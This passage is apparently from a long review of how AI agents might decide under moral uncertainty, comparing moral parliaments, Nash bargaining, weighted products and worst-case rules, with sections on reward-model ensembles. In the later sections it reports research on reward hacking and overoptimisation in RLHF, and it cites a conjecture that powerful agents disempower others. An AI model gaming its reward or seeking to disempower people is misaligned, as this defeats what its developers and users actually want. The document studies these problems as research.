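A real lottery would sometimes pick an option that hardly anyone supports. Newberry and Ord therefore keep another part of Bostrom's proposal, in which the delegates negotiate as if a lottery will decide but the option with the most votes wins. In this example, the compromise wins with 80 votes. The larger group gets 0.59, slightly less than it expected without a deal and much less than the 1 it could have had if its delegates had known the real rule. Newberry and Ord admit that members of a real parliament would eventually notice the deception, but we can stipulate that imaginary delegates never do.

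In Newberry and Ord's main example, Kira is choosing dinner. She gives 40% credence to a view on which only human welfare matters, 30% to one that also counts vertebrates, 10% to one that counts all animals, including clams, and 20% to an absolute ban on eating pork. The theory she thinks most likely recommends the pork pie. The option most likely to be permissible is linguine with clams, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would choose lentil curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it and the 10 delegates for all animals have good reason to bargain for votes against the clams. They reach this conclusion by judgement rather than calculation, because they don't specify how delegates reach a deal.

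### Trading votes across decisions

Delegates can bargain only if they have something to trade. Suppose the parliament's only decision is whether to flood the valley. The delegates for the nine accounts that ignore animals cast 90 votes for flooding, and the other 10 delegates vote against it. No deal would help both groups, so flooding wins. It would win by the same margin even if it scored −1,000 on the tenth account, whereas the weighted average would reject flooding at any score below −4 on that account.

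The minority does much better if the parliament settles many matters together. Suppose there are ten other decisions to make, each worth 6 points to the majority and only 1 point to the account that values animals. The animals' delegates can offer their 10 votes on each of these, 100 in all, in return for the majority's 90 votes for flooding. Each vote has a 1% chance of deciding a matter, so it is worth 0.06 points to the majority. The majority's delegates therefore expect to gain 6 points from the votes they receive and lose 5.4 from those they give up. The animals' delegates expect to gain 45 points and lose 1, so both groups accept and the agent spares the valley.

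If each of the other matters is worth as much to the majority as this one, a candidate with a weight of w must give up its votes on at least (1 − w)/w of them to gain every vote it lacks on this one. This number equals the trade-off rate. A candidate that regards one decision as catastrophic can therefore get its way, but one that regards many decisions as catastrophic can prevent only a few of the catastrophes. Newberry and Ord consider this an advantage, because a theory can't gain influence overall by treating everything as high-stakes, and so can't dominate as fanatical theories dominate an average.

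Ecoffet and Lehman built a similar system for AI agents that learn by trial and error. Each theory has a budget that it spends on votes over time, and at each step the agent takes the action with the largest weighted vote. They often had trouble training the theories' voting strategies to a stable equilibrium, and in some cases one may not exist. They also suggested, but did not test, that a theory could gain by creating high-stakes situations that make its rivals use up their budgets.

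### Straight lines and extreme options

Newberry and Ord use geometry to argue that maximising the weighted average favours extreme options. On a graph of utility under two candidates, option A might be at (100, 10) and option B at (10, 100). Points with the same weighted average lie on a straight line, whose slope depends on the weights and on how we scale the candidates' utilities. The option with the highest average is the first one this line touches as it slides in from the top right.

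A compromise at (50, 50) is below the straight line between A and B, whose midpoint is (55, 55). The sliding line always touches A or B first, so the average never selects the compromise, whatever the weights and the scale. A compromise at (60, 60) is above the line, but on this scale the average selects it only if the first candidate's weight is between about 0.44 and 0.56. Newberry and Ord think this preference for A or B is backwards, since each is barely acceptable under one candidate, while the compromise is fairly good under both.

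The argument is weaker for compromises below the line. Tossing a coin between A and B gives each candidate an expected utility of 55. If the utilities already reflect each candidate's attitude to risk, the coin toss ranks higher under both candidates than a compromise that guarantees each of them 50. Someone who still chooses the compromise must want to avoid a terrible result under whichever candidate loses the toss, even though the risk is worth taking under both.

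### The Nash bargaining solution

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, leave out the voting and replace the negotiations with a formula. They use a version of a rule that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950 for dividing the gains from cooperation. The agent chooses the option a, which may be a lottery, that maximises

(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(a) − dₙ)^pₙ

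Here pᵢ is the weight of candidate i and dᵢ is its utility at the disagreement point, the outcome if the bargainers fail to agree. The agent considers only options that are at least as good as the disagreement point for every candidate.

Multiplying one candidate's utilities by ten scales the product for every option by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the choice. The designers therefore don't need to put the candidates on a common scale. Splitting a candidate's weight among identical copies also makes no difference, because x^0.1 × x^0.2 = x^0.3.

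Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with two candidates, weighted 0.9 and 0.1, and three options, worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1). The disagreement point is zero for both candidates. The weighted averages of the options are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, so an agent that maximises the average picks the first option, which has zero value under the second candidate.

The Nash solution mixes the first two options. If the agent takes the second option with probability q and the first option otherwise, the expected utilities are 1 − 0.3q and 0.7q, and the product is

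(1 − 0.3q)^0.9 × (0.7q)^0.1

This is highest when q is 1/3, which gives expected utilities of 0.9 for the first candidate and 0.23 for the second, each out of a maximum of 1.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the Nash solution is the compromise, with no lottery, when both weights are between 0.3 and 0.7. If the scores are already on a common scale, averaging selects the compromise over the same range. Outside that range, the two rules differ. When the second candidate's weight falls from 0.31 to 0.29, its utility drops from 0.7 to 0 under averaging. Under the Nash solution, its expected utility drops only to 0.68, and then declines in proportion to its weight.

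But 0.23 is only an expectation. At a weight of 0.1, the draw has a two-thirds chance of selecting the first option, which gives the second candidate nothing. That is poor protection if we fear an outcome with no value under the correct candidate. Forbidding lotteries would make the agent choose the compromise, because the other two options both have a product of zero. But the agent would choose it at any weight above zero, so the first candidate would lose 30% of its maximum even if the second had only a one-in-a-million chance of being correct.

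### The weighted product

With the disagreement point at zero, the formula is the same as a rule Demski mentioned in his exchange with John Maxwell. The agent raises each candidate's utility to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. The product is zero if any candidate's utility is zero, so the agent never chooses an option that is certain to give one candidate zero when another option gives every candidate positive utility. Demski mentioned the rule to show that sacrificing a candidate isn't "an inevitable fact of decision theory", and added that the rule probably has its own problems.

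If the only options are flooding the valley and leaving it alone, flooding has a weighted product of 0 and leaving it alone has a weighted product of 50. The agent would flood only if flooding scored more than about 18 on the tenth account, whereas under the average the threshold is −4.

The product protects against near-ruin as weakly as logarithmic utility did in the river example, because its logarithm is the sum of wᵢ ln uᵢ. If the utility of a candidate with weight w is divided by k, the product stays the same when every other candidate's utility is multiplied by k^(w/(1 − w)). The table gives the required gain for each of the others.

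| Weight of the losing candidate | Gain that offsets a tenfold cut | Gain that offsets a hundredfold cut | Gain that offsets a millionfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29% | 67% | 364% |
| 0.01 | 2.4% | 4.8% | 15% |
| 0.001 | 0.23% | 0.46% | 1.4% |

If every candidate starts at 50, a hundredfold cut takes a candidate with a weight of 0.01 down to 0.5. An agent that maximises the product accepts this if each of the others gains about 4.8%, or 2.4 points, whereas an agent that maximises the average would accept it for half a point each. The product therefore requires almost five times as large a gain to justify near-ruin, but that gain is still small. The designers also have to set the zero point correctly, because avoiding an exact zero helps little if a world that scores 0.5 is already a catastrophe.

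An agent that learns about values from people's choices may also lack the information to apply such a rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) discusses Nash welfare, the version in which everyone has equal weight. Suppose one outcome is worth 1 to half the population and 0 to the rest, and another is worth 0.5 to everyone. The totals are equal, but the second outcome has the higher product. Data that records only which of two outcomes each person prefers can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences, because both choose each outcome half the time. Slightly richer questions, such as ones that reveal how strongly people feel, could in principle solve this.

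### What happens if nobody agrees?

In a wage negotiation, the disagreement point might be a strike. Moral theories don't negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if their talks broke down, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say we have to pick whichever disagreement point gives sensible results. Their suggestions include doing nothing, each candidate's worst available option, and a lottery in which each candidate's chance of dictating the choice equals its weight.

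Suppose the agent deciding about the valley can flood it, leave it alone or draw lots to decide between the two.

| Disagreement point | Chance that the agent floods the valley |
|---|---|
| The agent leaves the valley alone | 0% |
| Every candidate gets 0 | 6.7% |
| Every candidate gets its worst available option | 90% |
| A lottery decides which candidate dictates | 90% |
| The agent floods the valley | 100% |

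The candidates, weights and options are the same in every row. The first row gives the animals' candidate a veto over any change that hurts it, and the last gives the same veto to each of the nine others. The disagreement point is therefore like the common scale in a weighted average, in that the designers have to supply it and it can determine the result.

In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves applies the lottery version to eating meat. Her example is someone who is 90% sure that eating meat is permissible and slightly better than refraining, and who gives 10% credence to the view that it is seriously wrong. The Nash solution is to eat meat with a probability of 90%, whereas an agent that maximised the average would probably refrain. With only two options and no common scale, the Nash solution can't reflect how much more is at stake on the second view.

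A candidate with little to lose from a breakdown in bargaining has a strong position, which can lead to fanatical results. Suppose one option is worth 0 to a candidate with a weight of 0.01 and 100 to each of the others, while a second option is worth 100 to the unlikely candidate and 0 to each of the others. If a breakdown would leave the unlikely candidate at 0 and each of the others below −9,900, the Nash solution is to choose the unlikely candidate's favourite with probability 1. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think bargaining resists fanaticism somewhat better than the average does, but they don't claim it is immune.

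An option nobody would choose can also shift the disagreement point. In another of their examples, Abdullah awards grants and is unsure whether animals count morally. The table gives each project's value on the two views.

| Project | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 |
| Fighting a disease of humans and animals | 15 | 9 |
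| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

Suppose the two views have equal weight and the disagreement point is each view's worst option. Without the rat experiment, the Nash solution is to fight the disease. Adding the experiment lowers the worst score on the first view from 10 to −50. The difference between 10 and 15 then counts for much less, and the solution becomes cash. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would avoid this by taking the worst scores only from options on the Pareto frontier, which excludes the rat experiment. They note that the same fix works for a weighted average with normalised scores.

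Greaves points out that the formula also gives almost no guidance if the agent assigns any weight to a theory on which all outcomes are equally good. No option is better than the disagreement point on that theory, so its factor is zero, which makes the product zero for every option. The designers could remove completely indifferent theories, but because the formula ignores scale, an almost indifferent theory would still have its full weight in the bargaining.

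### Dividing resources in proportion

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, model the disagreement point on a market instead of a parliament. Each theory has a representative who owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the theory's weight. Representatives can spend their shares or make contracts with each other, and if they make no contracts, each spends its share on what its theory recommends. The paper uses the Nash solution to decide which contracts they make. Plant (2022) proposed an earlier version in *Wheeling and dealing*.

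The motivating case is Jane, who is giving away her fortune. Under one moral theory she should fund deworming pills for children abroad, and under another she should support local soup kitchens. Many people think she should divide the money in proportion to her confidence in each theory, and some large donors already do something like this. An agent that maximises the average would divide it that way only by coincidence. If Jane has 60% confidence in the first theory and 40% in the second, and each charity is five times as good as the other under the theory that favours it, maximising the average means giving everything to deworming.

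Lloyd shows in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* that if the disagreement point is a lottery or each theory's worst option, the Nash solution divides money in proportion to the theories' weights when utility is linear in money, but often doesn't otherwise. Suppose a global health theory has a weight of 0.6 and utility equal to the square root of its share, while a theory that favours future generations has a weight of 0.4 and linear utility. With the worst-option disagreement point, global health gets only 43% of the money, because its diminishing returns mean it gains less from a larger share.

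When a resource can be divided, ownership guarantees unlikely candidates a share of it. In the earlier river example, maximising the average gave the wildlife 1.2% of the water when utility was the square root of the share and none when it was linear. With a weight of 0.1, the wildlife's representative would own 10% of the water in both cases. With a weight of 0.01, it would own 1%, which may be worthless if the fish need a fifth of the flow to survive.

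The share is also worth less when one theory's spending undoes another's. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine that Jane gives equal weight to total utilitarianism, which favours a fertility charity, and anti-natalism, the view that creating people is wrong, which favours a contraception charity. Both theories also see some value in malaria nets. If f, c and m are the shares of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria, the two theories' utilities are

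10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m

If each representative spends half the money on its favourite charity, the effects cancel out and both theories score 0. If they agree to spend it all on malaria nets, both score 3, so they sign a contract to do that.

The result is much worse for the anti-natalist if its weight is only 0.1. Without a contract, 90% of the money goes to fertility and 10% to contraception, which gives the utilitarian a utility of 8 and the anti-natalist −8. The utilitarian would do worse than this if all the money went to nets. The Nash solution spends about 22% on nets and the rest on fertility, which leaves the anti-natalist at about −7.1. Maximising the average on this scale would put all the money into fertility and leave the anti-natalist at −10, so bargaining recovers less than a third of the loss.

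When options are indivisible, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory's representative a lottery ticket instead of a share, with a chance of winning equal to the theory's weight. The winner decides what happens, but representatives can make contracts before the draw. In their example, 10 giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. On Peter Singer's view, saving the giraffes scores 10, saving the canaries scores 20, and leaving both shafts unblocked, which saves some of each, scores 16. On Shelly Kagan's view, which values a canary's life at a quarter of a giraffe's, the scores are 10, 5 and 8. With equal weights, the lottery's expected score is 15 for Singer's representative and 7.5 for Kagan's. Leaving the shafts unblocked scores 16 and 8, so they agree to do that.

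If the representatives can't agree, the agent follows the lottery. An agent with 10% confidence that one should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others would therefore push him with a probability of 10%. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to take whichever option was most likely to win the lottery, as in Newberry and Ord's parliament. In the valley, where there are two options and no possible contract, the lottery gives the animals a 10% chance and the alternative gives them none.

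### One bargain or many?

The result of bargaining can depend on how many decisions the agent takes at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She gives equal weight to utilitarianism and common-sense morality, under which the combinations score as follows.

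| Combination | Utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats this as one decision, the Nash solution is to let two die and reduce extinction risk, so each theory gets its way on the issue it cares about more. If she treats it as two decisions, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each. All four combinations are then equally likely, and each theory has an expected utility of 0 instead of 9.

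A weighted average doesn't have this problem if the scale is fixed and the issues are separate, because making the best choice on each issue gives the best combination. Newberry and Ord accept that their parliament does have it, and that a series of separate votes can produce a result every theory considers worse than another available one. A single vote covering a whole lifetime would avoid this but would be too complicated to be practical, so they recommend using common sense to choose which issues to decide together.

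Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the scope needn't be arbitrary, because an agent's options are the plans it can decide on now. Almost anyone can settle both of Jenny's questions together, so she should, but nobody can choose a complete plan for the rest of their life. On this view, an agent that can plan further ahead should bargain over more matters together, which gives unlikely candidates more to trade.

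Parliaments can also make an agent's choices between pairs of options intransitive. Suppose three theories with equal weights rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Newberry and Ord call this intransitivity a major defect, but they also think it is almost unavoidable for an agent that avoids fanaticism, since the alternatives are recklessness and timidity.

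### Splitting the money or tossing a coin

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's other main objection is to the kind of caution the Nash solution provides. They imagine James, who has money to give to poverty relief or animal welfare and is unsure which does more good. If utility is linear in money, the average again picks a single charity, while the Nash solution, with each theory's worst option as the disagreement point, divides the money in proportion to his confidence in each theory.

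But the Nash solution equally allows him to draw lots, with chances in the same proportion, and give all the money to the winner. The product it maximises depends on each theory's expected utility, which is the same in both cases. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to divide the money would be just as happy with the draw. They therefore think the average handles the case better, because either returns diminish, in which case the average may also divide the money, or dividing it isn't the best choice.

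The same indifference matters for catastrophes, because the Nash solution rates an option that every candidate sees as a gamble between a wonderful and a terrible outcome as highly as one that every candidate sees as safe, provided the expected utilities are equal. The rule guards against large differences in the candidates' expected utilities, but not against a bad outcome.

In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that the Nash solution is inferior to at least one version of MEC, and named fanaticism as the most plausible reason to disagree. The version they published in 2024, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, is more neutral and describes the choice between the Nash solution and an average with normalised scores as an open question. Kaczmarek and colleagues are more optimistic about bargaining, partly because the second version of their account doesn't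 leave decisions to chance.

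## Is it safer to choose by the worst case?

Averaging allows a catastrophe under one candidate if the gains under the others are large enough, and bargaining often does too when that candidate's weight is small. A worst-case rule scores each option by its lowest utility under any candidate and chooses the option with the highest score, so it doesn't count those gains. It also ignores the weights, so a candidate with a weight of 0.01 counts for as much as one with a weight of 0.9.

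Softer versions of the rule take the weights into account:

- A tail average is the average score over only the least favourable few per cent of the probability.
- A disagreement penalty subtracts a multiple of the variance of the candidates' scores from the weighted average.
- A threshold rule excludes any option that scores below some level under a candidate with enough weight, then picks the highest average among the rest.

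### Five rules and four options

Suppose the reservoir agent has three candidates. On the one it considers most likely, only the towns matter. On another, only wild animals matter. It also gives a weight of 0.01 to an outlandish candidate on which only dragonflies matter, and dragonflies breed in still water.

| Option | Towns (0.89) | Wild animals (0.10) | Dragonflies (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood the valley | 60 | 0 | 20 |
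| Build a small dam | 55 | 30 | 10 |
| Leave it alone | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Turn the farmland into marsh | 15 | 60 | 100 |

The next table gives each option's score under each rule. The tail average covers the worst 5% of the probability, and the penalty is 0.02 times the variance. The threshold rule excludes any option that scores below 25 under any candidate with a weight of at least 0.05.

| Option | Weighted average | Worst case | Tail average | Disagreement penalty | Threshold |
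|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood the valley | 53.6 | 0 | 0 | 46.9 | excluded |
| Build a small dam | 52.1 | 10 | 26 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Leave it alone | 49.6 | 5 | 41 | 49.1 | 49.6 |
| Turn the farmland into marsh | 20.4 | 15 | 15 | 15.4 | excluded |
| Choice | Flood | Marsh | Leave alone | Small dam | Small dam |

Between them, the five rules choose every option on the list. The worst-case rule makes the strangest choice, the marsh, which the agent is 89% sure is by far the worst option. Without the dragonflies, the lowest scores would be 0, 30, 50 and 15, and the rule would leave the valley alone. With the dragonflies included, it would choose the marsh even if their weight were one in a billion.

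The worst-case rule also needs more than the common unit that the average needs. It compares one candidate's score with another's, so the scores must share a zero point too. Adding 100 to every dragonfly score raises every option's average by the same amount, so the average still favours flooding. But the dragonflies' scores are then never the lowest, so the worst-case rule favours leaving the valley alone. The three softer rules also need a common zero point.

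The tail average depends heavily on the size of the tail. For the small dam, the worst 5% is made up of the dragonflies' 1%, with a score of 10, and 4% from the animals, with a score of 30, so the average is 26. The agent would choose the marsh if the tail were 1% and the small dam if it were 60%.

The threshold rule gives wild animals a veto. If the small dam scored 24 for them instead of 30, no gain to the towns could make the agent build it. But splitting the animals' candidate into three versions, each with a third of its weight, would put every version below 0.05, and the agent would flood the valley. The designers could avoid this by adding up the weights of all the candidates that score an option below 25, as in John Maxwell's suggestion of forbidding plans with a 5% chance of falling below some level. They would also have to decide what the agent does if every option fails, as happens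 in this example with a threshold of 55.

A disagreement penalty can make an agent reject an improvement. Suppose one option scores 50 under every candidate, and another scores 50 under candidates with a total weight of 0.9 and 100 under the rest. The second option is better under some candidates and worse under none. Its average is 55 and its variance is 225, so a penalty of 0.05 times the variance reduces its score to 43.75, and the agent chooses the first option, which still scores 50. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that the penalised score can fall below the lowest score any candidate gives, which no weighting of those candidates could produce.

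### Armstrong's case against the minimum

Armstrong argued against the worst-case rule in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, using his model of linear, necessary and disastrous variables. He treated each way of choosing which variables matter as a candidate utility function, then compared an agent that averages over the candidates with one that maximises the lowest utility among them.

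The two agents treat disastrous variables in much the same way, because the exponential penalty dominates in both cases, but they treat linear variables differently. If people care about two out of ten linear variables, the agent that maximises the average counts all ten equally, while the agent that maximises the minimum counts only the two lowest. It would rather raise one of those two by a single unit than raise one of the others by 100. Armstrong thought this was a mistake, because a gain in one linear variable can make up for a loss in another.

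Maximising the minimum also lets a single improbable candidate rule out an option. Suppose only one of 10²⁴ candidate variables is necessary. An agent that maximises the minimum treats each as if it were certainly necessary, and won't let any fall to zero, whatever it could gain elsewhere. An agent that maximises the average weights each variable by its one in 10²⁴ chance of mattering.

If one of these variables is already at zero, the agent may sacrifice almost everything else to raise it, because the lowest utility is then zero however high the linear variables are. Suppose the linear variables total 1,000, and the agent can take a gamble that is certain to cut that total to 1 but has a one-in-a-billion chance of raising the other variable above zero. The gamble raises the expected minimum from zero to one billionth, so the agent takes it. The agent would do the same if the linear variables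 totalled a million, so there is no limit to how much value it may give up for a tiny chance of raising the lowest utility.

Armstrong admitted that the comparison was a little unfair, because he had built the averaged utility function with care but produced the alternative by just taking a minimum. The designers could improve the minimum by choosing functions that reflect likely trade-offs, but that would be much like building a good average. A minimum worked well in his 2018 budget model, but it covered the variables within each candidate, and the agent still averaged over the candidates.

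He concluded that designers can build any good reason for caution into the average. If someone objects that the average will cause a problem, they can ask how bad the problem is and how much they would give up to avoid it, then adjust the candidates' utilities accordingly. He said this argument was not fully proven. He also acknowledged that people may be too clever when they try to write down all their preferences, in which case the cruder minimum might be safer in practice.

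### Adversaries and untrustworthy weights

A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that an opponent may have chosen the unknown facts. The commenter's example was a vehicle crossing ground where an enemy has laid landmines, some of which are duds.

Suppose a mine is on one of two roads and has an 80% chance of exploding if a vehicle drives over it. If the driver thinks either road is equally likely to have the mine, the risk is 40% on each, so the driver might as well always take the shorter one. An enemy who expects this will put the mine there, raising the risk to 80%. If the driver tosses a coin, the risk is 40% wherever the mine is. The coin toss is therefore the best plan under a worst-case rule that compares the driver's possible plans, but it is no better than always taking the shorter road if the mine's two possible positions are given equal weight and averaged.

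Armstrong could reply that the driver should account for the enemy's likely response when assigning probabilities. That would also lead to the coin toss, but the driver must use worst-case reasoning to find those probabilities, by first working out where the enemy would do the most damage.

No enemy has hidden the truth about wild animals from the reservoir agent, but people who want the dam built might choose what evidence it sees. A strong search can have a similar effect without anyone intending it, because it tends to find the options whose average scores most exceed their true value.

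The weights may also be unreliable. Demski once wrote that Bayesian reasoning defeats the regressional form of Goodhart's law, but withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. Averaging over possible weights doesn't help. If the animals' weight in the original valley case is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, the agent acts as if it were 0.10 and floods the valley, because flooding averages 50.4 and leaving the valley alone scores 50. An agent that chooses by the worst weight in that range, 0.15, scores flooding at 0.85 × 56 = 47.6 and leaves the valley alone.

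Hahami and colleagues derive a rule that depends on how far the agent distrusts its weights. They imagine an adversary who can change the probabilities to make an option look as bad as possible, but who pays a price that rises with the size of the change. With candidates and weights, an option's score is

S(a) = −β ln(Σ wᵢ e^(−uᵢ(a)/β))

where β (beta) sets the price. If β is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything, and the score is the weighted average. As β approaches zero, the score approaches the lowest score that any candidate gives. The disagreement penalty is an approximation to this rule, and is exact when the scores are normally distributed.

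In the table of four options, the agent floods the valley if β is above about 100, builds the small dam if it is between about 1.1 and 100, and creates the marsh if it is lower. At a β of 20, the adversary's best way to make flooding look bad is to raise the animals' weight from 0.10 to 0.68, which reduces flooding's score from 53.6 to 38.2, below the small dam's 49.2. Moderate distrust is therefore enough to rule out flooding, but the effect on the dragonflies determines the choice only when distrust is extreme.

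This rule supports Armstrong's thesis, because choosing the highest S(a) is the same as choosing the highest weighted average of −e^(−u/β). The agent can therefore get the same caution by giving every candidate steeply diminishing returns and then averaging. The designers still have to choose β, and they can't derive it from the candidates. Taking the worst case over a list of candidates also doesn't protect anything that all of them leave out.

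### Eckersley's uncertain objectives

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have an exact utility function. He starts from Gustaf Arrhenius's proofs in population ethics that several attractive principles can't all be true. The proofs arrange possible worlds in a circle so that each world is better than the one before it according to one of the principles. Going all the way round would make a world better than itself, so any complete ranking of the worlds must break at least one of the principles.

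Eckersley's first solution is to let the agent leave some comparisons undecided. He proves that it must leave at least two in the circle undecided, because accepting all but one would imply an answer to the last.

His other solution is to give the agent a probability that one world is better than another. Every complete ranking breaks at least one principle, so the chances of breaking each of them must add up to at least 1. In a circle of n steps, at least one principle therefore has at least a 1/n chance of being broken. With four principles, the agent can't be more than 75% confident in each of the four.

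An agent with such an objective still needs a rule for acting. Eckersley suggests that it could take the action most likely to be best if that action leads the next most likely by some margin, and otherwise ask a person. This helps when two actions are about equally likely to be best, but like choosing the option most likely to be right, it ignores how much is at stake. In the table of four options, flooding is best under candidates with a total weight of 0.89, and the marsh is best under candidates with a total of 0.11. The agent therefore floods the valley without asking unless the required margin is more than 78 percentage points.

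Leaving comparisons undecided is more cautious. For example, the agent could call an option better only if every candidate agrees. No two options in the table meet that standard, so the agent can't rank any of them. Eckersley lists possible responses, such as doing nothing, asking for supervision, choosing at random or searching for a clearly better action, and says none of these is ideal.

Eckersley also conjectures, without proving either claim, that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives. The second conjecture can't apply to an agent that averages over fixed candidate objectives, since that agent acts as if it were certain.

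### Tests with several reward models

AI developers face a similar choice of rules when they combine reward models. A reward model is a neural network that predicts which answers people will prefer, and developers train it on people's comparisons of answers. They then train a language model to produce answers that score highly, or have it write many answers and keep the one that scores highest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the learned reward as a surrogate for the utility that developers want to increase. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises but that utility doesn't.

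Researchers often train several reward models and combine their scores, a method called ensembling. Each reward model serves as a candidate, but they all estimate the same thing, so if one gives a much lower score than the others, at least one of them is wrong. Researchers can also check the chosen answers against a standard they treat as correct. Nobody has such a standard for whether wild animals matter, and a low score on that question may reflect a real moral disagreement. These tests therefore measure how well a rule resists errors in a learned reward, not whether it treats rival moral views fairly.

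In a recent comparison, the choice of rule made almost no difference. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had a small language model write 32 answers to each of a set of school maths problems, then used five AI judges to pick the best. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer on 12 of the 120 test problems. Choosing by the minimum score gave 13, as did the mean with a disagreement penalty, and the best single judge gave 9. At least one of the 32 answers was correct on 44 of the problems, so every rule failed on most of the problems where it could have succeeded. The test was small and used a weak model, and it can't rule out modest differences between the rules.

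Afrin and Shihab also prove that no rule that uses only the judges' scores can detect an error that all the judges share. If an answer is worth 50 and every judge scores it 80, the scores are the same as those for an answer worth 80. The minimum is 80, and the penalty has no effect because the judges don't disagree.

Partly shared errors limit the benefit of adding judges. If J judges have errors of equal size and the average correlation between them is ρ (rho), averaging reduces the variance of the error by as much as

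J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests on real models, four judges were worth about 1.5.

Other methods use warning signs that don't depend on disagreement. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a second network to predict the internal features that a reward model computes for an answer. Large prediction errors suggest that the answer is unlike those the network has seen, so the method lowers that answer's score. This made choosing the highest-scoring answer more resistant to reward hacking. A version that didn't use the reward model's features helped little or not at all.

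Developers often train a model cautiously on a fixed set of data, keeping it close to its original behaviour, because they assume this will make later training safer. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that this caution can instead increase reward hacking when the model later learns from its own new answers. The caution studied there limits how much the model changes, whereas the worst-case rule takes a minimum over reward models, so the result isn't direct evidence against that rule.

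Another approach is to retrain the reward models repeatedly, much as an agent might keep asking people what they want. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) finds that each round reduces overoptimisation, but that the gains begin to level off after three rounds and never eliminate it completely.

### Earlier evidence for the worst case

The early results were more favourable to worst-case rules. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained five much smaller reward models on the same set of its judgements, each with a different random seed. In one version, they reversed 25% of the judgements to imitate disagreement between human raters.

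They then had a language model write up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and picked the best by the mean, the minimum or the mean with a disagreement penalty. Compared with a single small reward model, all three rules improved the final result by up to about 30% with clean data and 75% with noisy data. With noisy data, as the number of answers grew, choosing by the mean eventually led to answers that the large model scored lower, but choosing by the minimum or the penalised mean did not.

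When Coste and colleagues trained the language model on the scores instead, the minimum and the penalty reduced the problem but didn't remove it. To remove it, they had to add a second, small penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, this second penalty had to be 20 times as large, and performance suffered noticeably.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached less optimistic conclusions using comparisons made by people. The rules generally differed little in their results, though the mean usually did best or close to it and the minimum did worse overall. How the reward models differed from one another mattered more. On one summarisation task, summaries picked by a single reward model beat the original model's 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with five reward models whose random seeds differed only in the final stage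 of training, and to 90% with five trained separately from the start.

But even those five shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of lists among its answers rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% among the answers people preferred. Summaries doubled in length. The reward models all scored these changes as improvements, so combining their scores didn't help. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models' scores differ in useful ways for answers similar to their training data, but may all be wrong in the same way for very different ones.

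Comparisons between two answers show only the difference in reward, so each reward model can add its own constant to the reward of every answer to a given question. The minimum across models then depends on these arbitrary constants. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by training each model to keep the sum of the two rewards in every comparison close to zero.

Some researchers still prefer the minimum. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) chose it over the mean because it was simpler and better suited to reducing uncertainty. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) builds the minimum into a newer training method.

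### Stopping before anyone loses

An agent can also prepare for the worst case by stopping its optimisation early. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied simulated agents in small worlds such as grids and mazes of branching paths. Each agent maximised a proxy reward that differed from the true one. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell as optimisation became stronger.

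Karwowski and colleagues measure the difference between two reward functions as an angle. At an angle of zero, the two rank all possible behaviour in the same way, and the larger the angle, the more they can disagree. Suppose the designers know only that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy. Each step of training changes the agent's behaviour and raises the proxy, but later steps raise it less for the same amount of change. Karwowski and colleagues prove that training should stop when this rate falls below sin θ times the highest possible rate. For an angle of 30 degrees, the threshold is half the highest possible rate. Beyond this point, further training would lower the reward according to at least one reward function within the angle.

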